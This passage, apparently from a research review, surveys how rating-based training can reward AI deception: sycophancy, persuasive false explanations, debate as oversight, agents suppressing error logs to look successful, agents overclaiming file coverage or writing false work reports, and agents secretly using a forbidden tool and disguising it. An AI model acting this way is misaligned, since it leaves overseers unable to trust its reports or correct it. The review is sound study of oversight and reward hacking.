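| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those could not have told that one chatbot was misleading its customers. The effect on sycophancy in general, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was much smaller. On a sycophancy benchmark, immediate feedback raised the model's score from 0.685 to 0.700, and hindsight feedback lowered it to 0.667. In the chatbots' task, one fact also settled whether the advice was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

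These results are compatible with the return of reward hacking in the loan experiment. A chatbot's praise can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, but the trained model in the loan experiment could influence the frozen model's decision because it wrote the summary behind that decision. The loan data also rewarded a use of nationality that the researchers didn't want. Hindsight protects against a model that makes the future sound better than it will be, as long as raters can trust the result they see. Foresight protects against a model that sets up a misleading result several steps in advance, but only if the preparations look worse to the rater than honest work does.

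Rating a step after its results are known is not much better at catching a fraudulent contract than rating it before, if the rater sees only the profit. The later rating would help if the victims had complained by then. Farquhar and colleagues regard sycophancy as a single-step problem. They would still have raters judge each step before its results are known, and would give them other help in dealing with sycophancy.

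### Step ratings in 2026

Developers often reward individual steps without adopting MONA. As Lindner explained to Filan, they usually score each step and train the model to maximise the sum. The ordinary reinforcement learning in the DeepMind experiments did this and still produced multi-step hacks. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites research that identifies summing the scores as a primary cause of reward hacking with step-level reward models. The proposed remedy is to value a position by the lowest later score instead of the sum, so that many good-looking steps can't make up for a bad one.

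Step scores can also make a model worse at finishing its work. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a model trained to edit videos using a judge's score for each step as well as a score for the result. After the 30th update, the step scores kept rising while the results got worse. The model was cut off in 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% when it trained on results alone. Phasing out the step scores between the 20th and 30th updates reduced the problem. This is the opposite of MONA's remedy, and it makes sense when the developer trusts the final score more than the judge's step scores.

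*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes a more limited use of step feedback. An automatic check determines whether the model has solved the task. Penalties for faulty steps, such as repeated tool calls, can only reduce the credit for a success, so a failed attempt can't earn credit for steps that look tidy.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) mainly detects and corrects reward hacking, much as Farquhar and colleagues advised for the models of 2025. It audits the model's work throughout training and gives no reward to attempts with a confirmed hack. The share of such attempts stayed below 2%, but that figure excludes any hacks the audits missed, which are the ones MONA is meant to prevent.

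## Rewarding the model for explaining itself

A rating depends on what the rater understands, whereas a profit figure is the same whether or not anyone understands how the company earned it. A rater who can't see the point of a good action will probably give it a low score, so the model can gain by explaining the action. Cotra listed this among the practices that could help people keep or improve their control over a model, since they can question or veto a plan they understand.

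But ratings reward an explanation for raising the score, and a false explanation can do that too. Say a model proposes sound contracts and fraudulent ones equally often. Its explanations persuade the rater to approve a sound contract with probability $a$ and a fraudulent one with probability $b$. Then

$$\text{approval rate} = \frac{a+b}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{rater's accuracy} = \frac{a+(1-b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

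If $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 20%, the model wins approval half the time and the rater is right 80% of the time. Clearer explanations of the sound contracts might raise $a$ to 100%, which would raise the approval rate to 60% and the rater's accuracy to 90%. More convincing explanations of the fraudulent contracts might instead raise $b$ to 40%, which would also raise the approval rate to 60% but lower the rater's accuracy to 70%. The model earns the same reward either way, so training favors the honest improvement only if it is easier to learn.

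Farquhar and colleagues would allow an agent trained with MONA to explain why its action is a good idea before the rater approves it, but they warn that this "can make single-step reward hacking more likely". A single misleading argument may be enough to get a bad action approved.

### Explanations that a rater can check

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes how the model actually reached its answer, and *plausible* if it sounds right to the reader. A model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that leaves out whatever decided the answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) therefore set faithfulness aside and ask whether the explanation gives a person something to check, and whether each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds.

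One example is a model that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's $J$ requirements at random, such as a speaker's available hours, and compares it with fixed records. This check finds an existing conflict with probability at least $1/J$. With 20 requirements and a single conflict, that is only 5%, so the organiser might as well check all 20. Other tasks allow much stronger checks. Freivalds' check, a random test of whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly, catches a wrong product at least half the time without redoing the multiplication. Five independent tests miss a wrong product with probability at most 1/32.

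People make mistakes in checking, and a true claim has to pass every check. If a person does each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim may pass five checks only about 77% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can still be more reliable than one large one if each small check is sufficiently easier to do. They tested a version of the procedure only with language models in both roles, so they did not measure how reliably people would do the checks.

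The rater also needs a way to notice what the explanation leaves out. The conference organiser has a list of speakers and rooms and would see that the model had skipped one, but a rater looking at Cotra's financial contracts has no such list. The model chooses which clauses to explain, so it could say only true things about them and never mention the clause that amounts to theft. Letting the rater choose the questions helps, though the model's answers can influence what the rater asks next. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by fixing in advance the probability that each round uses a standard check, such as a randomly chosen requirement.

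If a rater can't test the steps in an explanation or notice its gaps, the explanation can persuade the rater but can't help them judge whether the answer is right. Developers can train models to write answers that people find easier to check, though this tends to make the answers somewhat less accurate.

### How well false explanations persuade people

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much more often people adopt an answer when a model argues for it than when it only states it. Students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then got advice on five of them from GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, the last question was always one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model always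 recommended the wrong answer. Of the students who saw only a line stating that answer, 17% adopted it, compared with 42% of those who could discuss it with the model for up to five minutes.

The model's record mattered only if students knew it. Some students learned the right answer after every conversation. A model that had been right four times in a row then talked 67% of them out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for a model that had been wrong four times. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who approve actions before the results are known are much like the students without feedback, unless the developer later tells them how the actions turned out.

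True arguments did have an advantage on some questions. In the first two experiments, the opening conversation was about a question the student felt sure of. When the model disagreed, it persuaded 84% of students if its answer was true and 57% if it was false. The advantage disappeared on the questions students felt least sure of. In the first experiment, the model succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, which is not a significant difference. So in terms of the contract example, $a$ and $b$ were about equal on the questions where a rater would most need an explanation.

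Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. A model trained on ratings would have no such instruction, but it could still learn to persuade if persuasion earned higher ratings. Students who had seen the unreliable model fail repeatedly also couldn't say whether it was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them.

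### One adviser or two

In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer to a less informed judge, who can usually ask questions. In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. They hoped that telling the truth would be the best strategy for both advisers, because an opponent could expose a lie.

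The best-known early success is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about science fiction stories. Only the advisers could read the stories. They could quote from them, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Each adviser defended an assigned answer, so a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose correctly.

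| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposing advisers | 88% | 76% |

The formula for the contracts also applies to the lone adviser. At 54% accuracy, the AI judges accepted a right answer only 8 percentage points more often than a wrong one. For human judges, the gap was 56 points.

Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most convincing, which is a rough stand-in for training on approval. With a lone adviser, the AI judge's accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive, because advisers defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. A lone adviser that always won would leave the judge at 50%. In debate, accuracy rose. Two debaters can't both win, so making both more skilled can't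 raise approval for right and wrong answers together. The effect on accuracy depends on which side benefits more, and on these stories the side with the right answer did.

The human judges' mistakes show what a second adviser contributes. When judges had only one adviser, their most common mistake was failing to get the important quotations from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opposing adviser has a reason to supply those quotations. Judges in debates most often made mistakes because the adviser defending the right answer chose poor quotations.

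This success depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. The judge's main handicap, not having the text, was also unusual. A rater facing a complicated contract may have all of it and still not understand it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied that second kind of handicap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser and mostly weaker models as judges. When advisers had to defend assigned answers, judges did better with debate than with a lone adviser. But on tasks where the judge could see everything the advisers saw, judges did little or no better with debate than when they answered alone. Gemini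 1.5 Pro did worse on the text questions when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly.

In many of these failures, the judge received a good explanation and didn't use it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge chose wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument.

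They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a model would behave in training. A lone adviser then persuaded judges equally well whether its choice was right or wrong. On text questions where nothing was hidden, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge that always agreed would have been 84% accurate without catching any mistakes, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the judge can supervise the adviser. When the adviser had an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

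People have shown similar deference. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI model helping them was usually but not always right. Its first answer was right for 75% of the questions. Participants were 55% accurate before talking to it and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better by always accepting its first answer.

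Half of the participants had first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate on average. Reading both sides seems to have made people more sceptical in general, which is a disadvantage when the model is right.

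*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, using a stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose again after the debate or consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, with a lone adviser, did not improve it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Unlike the judges of the science fiction stories, these participants had no verified quotations. Still, 57.6% is not far above chance, and a reward signal that is wrong two times in five would be a poor basis for training. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

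The effect of debate varied among AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't assume a method that helps people will also work when a weaker model is the judge.

### Debate as a source of rewards

A judge's verdict can serve directly as a reward. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested how accurate such rewards would be. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. A weaker model then reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.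 No model has to defend an answer it would reject, so this is a fairer test of consultancy than the earlier experiments with assigned answers.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. All of them have known answers, so the researchers could check every label. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. This penalises judges that approve everything. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all is 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.42.

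The table shows how many points debate added to the judges' macro-F1. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
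| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted as right, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Reducing false positives is more valuable than reducing mistaken rejections, because a false positive teaches the model that a flawed solution is acceptable, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward.

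Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less of the work when a critic was present, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. Because neither condition was met in these pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

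Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the scores, and judges gave the same verdict with or without them in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, using a second independent proposer instead of a critic still did worse than debate, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. For a single reward label, one good critique may therefore be nearly as useful as a whole debate, which is one reason to train models as critics.

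These results come from five pairings of models, all with AI judges. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Code and logic puzzles have definite answers that a judge can test, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether debate would help with work that is harder to verify, such as research plans. They measured only the accuracy of the labels and didn't train any model on them.

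Other researchers have started to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy on mathematics through reinforcement learning with a weaker AI as the judge, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A 2026 paper led by Kenton gave the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback.

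### When the explanation is a record of the work

Models that work as agents often deliver an answer with an account of the steps they took to reach it. An account that claims careful checking might make an overseer less careful. In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this on five AI overseers but no human ones.

Each of 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a modest price and good service. The assistant's recommendation either met all of them or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the overseer could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied only the record of the assistant's work, from no record to eight steps. In one of the eight steps, the assistant claimed to have rechecked the requirement that a bad recommendation broke.

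The false claims didn't fool the overseers. Across 4,551 judgments, they rejected 99.3% of the bad recommendations without a record and 100% with the most elaborate record. But they also wrongly rejected more of the good ones. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, that rate rose from 39% without a record to 60% with the most elaborate one. Qwen3-next-80b, the worst affected overseer, went from 58% to 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed much less.

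In about 60% of these wrongful rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that complaint. Longer records still made three of the five overseers more likely to reject good recommendations, and Qwen3-next-80b's rejection rate for these rose from 25% to 65%. In some of these rejections, the overseer treated the lack of a review confirming a requirement as evidence that the restaurant didn't meet it.

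If a developer used such an overseer to provide rewards, a model could get more reward by saying less about its work, the opposite of the incentive Cotra hoped for. Human raters may well react differently. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led people to rely too much on automated advice. In their own experiment, the overseer could always see the review that exposed the mistake, so a confident record might still hide a mistake when the overseer can't see that evidence.

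## When raters see only part of what the model did

The raters who approved the simulated robot hand in 2017 could judge a grasp, but they couldn't see that the hand was only between the object and the camera, without holding the object. OpenAI solved the problem by giving them a better view, but that wouldn't be enough for raters judging Cotra's financial contracts.

The robot could learn the trick without planning it, because it tried many movements and training reinforced the ones that raters liked. An agent that installs software or searches the web can learn similar tricks in the same way if raters see only a log or a final answer.

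### A rater's guess at what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe this failure mathematically. The agent sees everything in its environment, while the rater sees only an observation $o$, such as a log file. From $o$, the rater forms a belief about what happened and rates the expected value under that belief:

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

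Here $s$ is the actual sequence of events, $G(s')$ is how good a sequence $s'$ would be by the rater's own values, and $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability the rater gives to $s'$ after seeing $o$. The rater compares observations according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected values as the scores. An ordinary reward model trained on the comparisons learns $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, which measures how good events look to the rater, and reinforcement learning maximises it.

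In the paper's main example, an agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The drivers are worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points, and failing subtracts 5. The agent can also add a few characters to the command that suppress any error message. A hidden failure subtracts 6 points, because the rater dislikes the concealment as well as the failure. A successful installation produces a success message either way.

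If the installation works half the time, the agent averages $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-4) = 3.5$ points with normal logging and 3.0 if it suppresses errors. A rater who sees a log that mentions only the drivers can't tell whether the agent stopped there, for 1 point, or hid a failure, for −5. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, the rater would value the log at −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

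| Action | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training therefore favours suppressing errors, even though the rater strongly suspects that the model sometimes does this. Normal logging would look better only if the rater thought a hidden failure was more than five times as likely as an early stop, which means a probability above 83%.

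More suspicion doesn't always help, however. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers and take the 1 point. But stopping leaves a short log, and a rater who is 90% sure that such a log conceals a failure values it at −4.4. An attempt with normal logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater can see its outcome, so training favours attempting an installation that will probably fail. In this example, when the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the right choice. Attempting the installation with errors suppressed always looks better than stopping, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success adds a success message.

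### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes with two quantities:

$$E^{+}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) - G(s)\bigr) \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; G(s) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)\bigr)$$

The *overestimation error* $E^{+}$ is how much better events look than they are, and the *underestimation error* $E^{-}$ is how much worse they look. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Averaging the two errors over everything a policy might do gives $\bar{E}^{+}$ and $\bar{E}^{-}$. Averaging $G$ in the same way gives the policy's true value $J$, and averaging $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ gives its apparent value $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$.

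A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error than the truly best policy and looks better. For example, suppressing the CUDA errors raises the overestimation error $\bar{E}^{+}$ from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error than the truly best policy but is truly worse. For example, the agent that attempts a hopeless installation in full view removes an underestimate of 5.4 points but loses 3.5 points of real value.

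In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, one of the researchers, gave Filan two examples from his childhood. When he was told to clean the house but wanted to play, he could sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He could also overjustify by carrying his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents would see him working, although this took longer and interrupted their television.

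The first of these counts as deceptive under the definition even if the agent doesn't understand what the rater believes. Emmons said the team had deliberately avoided any claim about the agent's internal reasoning and had in mind behaviour learned by trial and error. The definition does depend on the rater's beliefs, so the same behaviour could count as deceptive with one rater and not with another.

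The paper's other example shows an agent filling the log to impress the rater. The agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. A successful installation scores 5 points more than stopping after Python, and a failed one scores 1 point less. By default, the installer reports only errors, so success leaves no message. A verbose setting produces a long report of the success, which lowers the score by 1 point because the rater would rather not read it.

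If the installation works half the time, the quiet option averages 2 points and the verbose one 1.5. When a log doesn't mention NumPy and the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent installed it, the rater values the log at 0.5 points. The quiet option then appears to average −0.25, because its successes earn little credit and its failures are visible, so training favours the verbose option. If the rater instead assumes a 90% chance of a quiet success, the agent scores highest by stopping after Python and letting the rater assume that NumPy is there. The rater values this at 4.5 points, although its true value is 0. By the definitions above, stopping is both deceptive inflation and overjustification.

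Training favours the verbose setting when the rater's trust is below 30%, and stopping when it is above. It never favours the quiet installation, although that is the best choice at every level of trust.

### Why at least one of them must occur

Suppose a policy $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ has the highest apparent value but not the highest true value, and a policy $\pi^{*}$ has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues prove that $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^{*}$.

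The result follows from an identity:

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

The policy $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ than $\pi^{*}$ but a lower $J$. The error terms must therefore favour $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ by more than it loses in true value, which requires a higher $\bar{E}^{+}$, a lower $\bar{E}^{-}$, or both. In the CUDA example, suppressing errors loses half a point of true value but gains one and a half points from the rater's mistakes.

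The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Its link to RLHF also assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that fully maximises the learned reward. It makes a generous assumption about raters too, that they calculate expected value correctly and their choices depart from it only through noise. RLHF doesn't appear in the identity itself, and Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO. Emmons told Filan he suspected that the same tension exists whenever something selects actions by how good people believe the results are, though he wanted to check the mathematics.

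A rater's beliefs about the agent affect the ratings, and the ratings shape the agent's policy. Filan pointed out that a rater who expects deception will get an agent that overjustifies, while a rater who hardly expects it will get one that deceives. This makes it hard to escape the theorem by giving raters accurate beliefs. If a rater knew exactly which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly about it, apparent and true value would be equal, but the rater's beliefs would have to match an agent that those beliefs had helped to train.

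Overjustification is arguably the lesser worry. Filan liked the idea of a robot that works to keep him informed, and Emmons agreed that the loss could be seen as what the robot gives up to be cautious. Cotra wanted ratings to give models an incentive to explain themselves, and overjustification comes with that incentive. The verbose NumPy log loses only half a point, but the hopeless CUDA installation loses 3.5, so the loss can be large when a suspicious rater has no easy way to check.

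### Correcting for what the rater believed

If developers know what raters believed, they may be able to recover what the raters wanted. Emmons gave Filan the example of a rater whose screen swaps red and blue. Ordinary RLHF would learn that the rater likes blue, but a learner that accounted for the swap would infer that the rater likes red. Similarly, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest attributing raters' approval of the robot hand to the grasp they believed they saw, rather than to the hand's real position.

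How much this recovers depends on whether the rater's beliefs vary enough between observations. In the NumPy example, it recovers the value of a quiet success. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a quiet success scores the log half a point above the value of stopping. The learner can work out the value of stopping from other logs that leave the rater in no doubt. The half point must then be 10% of the value of a quiet success, so that value is 5 points.

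In the CUDA example, a success message looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, and success is worth 10 points in both. The ratings reveal only the average, so they would be the same if success were worth nothing with normal logging and 20 points with errors suppressed. A learner that settled on those values would train the agent to suppress errors, even though it had modelled the rater's beliefs correctly. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the rater would give the same answers under either set of values.

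Lang and colleagues prove that the ratings fix the true values up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, written

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ contains the rater's beliefs, and $\ker \mathbf{B}$ is the set of changes in value that average to zero under each of those beliefs. $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ adds up the rewards of individual states, and $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ is the set of totals it can produce. A change that belongs to both sets leaves every rating the same. If the only such change is zero, the ratings determine the agent's true goal.

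To test the theory, Lang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of a simulated rater. They compared ordinary RLHF with a version that used the rater's beliefs.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief when the log has no message | Ordinary RLHF | With beliefs modelled | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Normal logging |
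| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal logging | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose installation | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and modelling the rater's beliefs corrected three. The researchers attributed one of those corrections, the CUDA installation with a 10% chance, to luck, because the ambiguity remained. In a further test, they varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties, and ordinary RLHF switched from one behaviour to another where the theory predicted, except in four NumPy cases. These experiments confirm the algebra, but the rater followed the assumed formula exactly and the learner knew the rater's beliefs.

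Nobody has such a table of beliefs for real raters. Lang and colleagues show that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity. Otherwise, a learner can pick values that fit all the ratings but produce an even worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

Lang and Forré also doubt that people form probabilities over whole sequences of events. In their version, a rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and believes each to be present to some degree. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about different observations are varied enough to separate the features. Developers don't know which features a rater uses, so Lang and Forré propose adapting a large pretrained model whose internal concepts may be rich enough to include them. They did not test this. Emmons suggested to Filan the simpler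 approach of asking a language model what a person would believe after seeing the log, then giving that answer to the reward model.

Penalising an agent for hiding anything would be simpler still, but would sometimes penalise the best action, which in the NumPy example leaves no message. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as a person must sometimes reduce what the person sees. The assistant may do this to communicate something only it knows, because the person makes more mistakes with complete information, or to learn the person's preferences from their choices. The last reason disappears if the person can simply tell the assistant what they prefer.

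### Agents that work out of sight

In an ordinary chat, the user can read the whole answer, but coding and browsing agents do much of their work outside the answer the user reads. Lang and colleagues gave the example of ChatGPT, which read web pages that users never saw while they rated its answers with a thumbs up or down.

By 2026, developers often had access to more of an agent's work than they could read. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents write, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) felt they had to review everything again each time an agent fixed a mistake, since it might have changed other parts of the code.

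Many developers approve risky actions one at a time, but approving them can become a habit. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't measure how many bad ones get through. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption.

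A full record of the agent's actions doesn't solve the problem if it is too tedious to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes three earlier user studies in which people found basic records cumbersome to verify. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

People therefore rely on the agent's own report, which can be wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and report how much they had covered. All the files would have fitted in the models' working memory. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, yet agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 attempts. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the report either claimed full coverage or didn't disclose the gap.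 Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Reports from everyday work have similar faults. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed a database that was missing its tables. Its new routine discarded every command for creating a table because each began with a comment. The user found out only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

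Both studies show that a rater who relied on the agent's reports would often reward work the agent hadn't done. If training then made such false reports more common, that would be deceptive inflation. Neither study shows that ratings caused the false reports, since the researchers observed finished models and didn't train any.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained agents using automatic rewards in place of human raters. In one task, small models answered questions by searching for information, but could also use a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers. The reward depended only on the final answer. The models' use of the forbidden tool rose from fewer than 1% of questions before training to nearly all of them afterwards, and they sometimes presented the answer as the result of an ordinary search.

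Li and colleagues then added a monitor that read the full record and penalised deception. With a fixed monitor, two of the three models still used the tool for almost every question, and the other used it for over a third. When the researchers kept training the monitor alongside the agent, and had another model check the monitor's reports of deception against the record, use of the tool fell to about zero. A developer who wants this protection has to keep the full record and pay for a monitor to read it.

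People could do some of that reading. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones based on a partial view. Emmons told Filan that developers could also build tools for investigating what an agent had done, and that one could in principle measure whether the better ratings were worth the cost of the tools and the raters' time. In the file reviews, a simple tool that listed the files the agent had opened would have exposed every false claim to have reviewed them all.

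## When raters see the work but cannot judge it

A list of opened files can show a rater whether an agent read what it claimed to have read. Cotra's financial contracts pose a different problem, because the rater can already see every clause. The harm comes from how the clauses interact, and a rater who doesn't understand that interaction can reread the contract and still approve it.

The damage from such approvals depends on how often the model gets the work right and whether the raters' mistakes follow a pattern.

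### The same raters on a harder task

Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a share $q$ of the model's attempts is right, the share of approved answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-q)}{0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q)}$$

The table shows what happens to 1,000 attempts as the task gets harder.

| Right answers | Right and approved | Wrong and approved | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
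|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 84% |

The raters are equally good in every row, but the harder tasks have more wrong answers for them to miss and fewer right ones to approve. To keep the share of approved answers that are wrong at 31% when only 2% of attempts are right, raters would have to approve about 0.8% of wrong answers instead of 10%. They would more likely get worse, since a task that is harder to do is often harder to judge. If they approved 30% of wrong answers, 94% of the approved answers would be wrong.

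Asking raters to compare answers doesn't avoid the problem. When 2% of answers are right, about 96% of randomly drawn pairs contain two wrong answers, and the rater can only reward whichever looks better.

### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that training finds

Even so, getting 84% of approvals wrong does not necessarily ruin training. A rater's mistake is random if another rater, or the same rater on another day, would probably have judged that answer correctly. A systematic mistake recurs no matter how many raters the developer asks.

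Suppose a developer accepts an answer only if three raters approve it. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve a wrong answer with probability $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand, and a right one with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%. With 2% of attempts right, only about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the three raters make exactly the same mistakes, 84% of the accepted answers are wrong, the same as with one rater.

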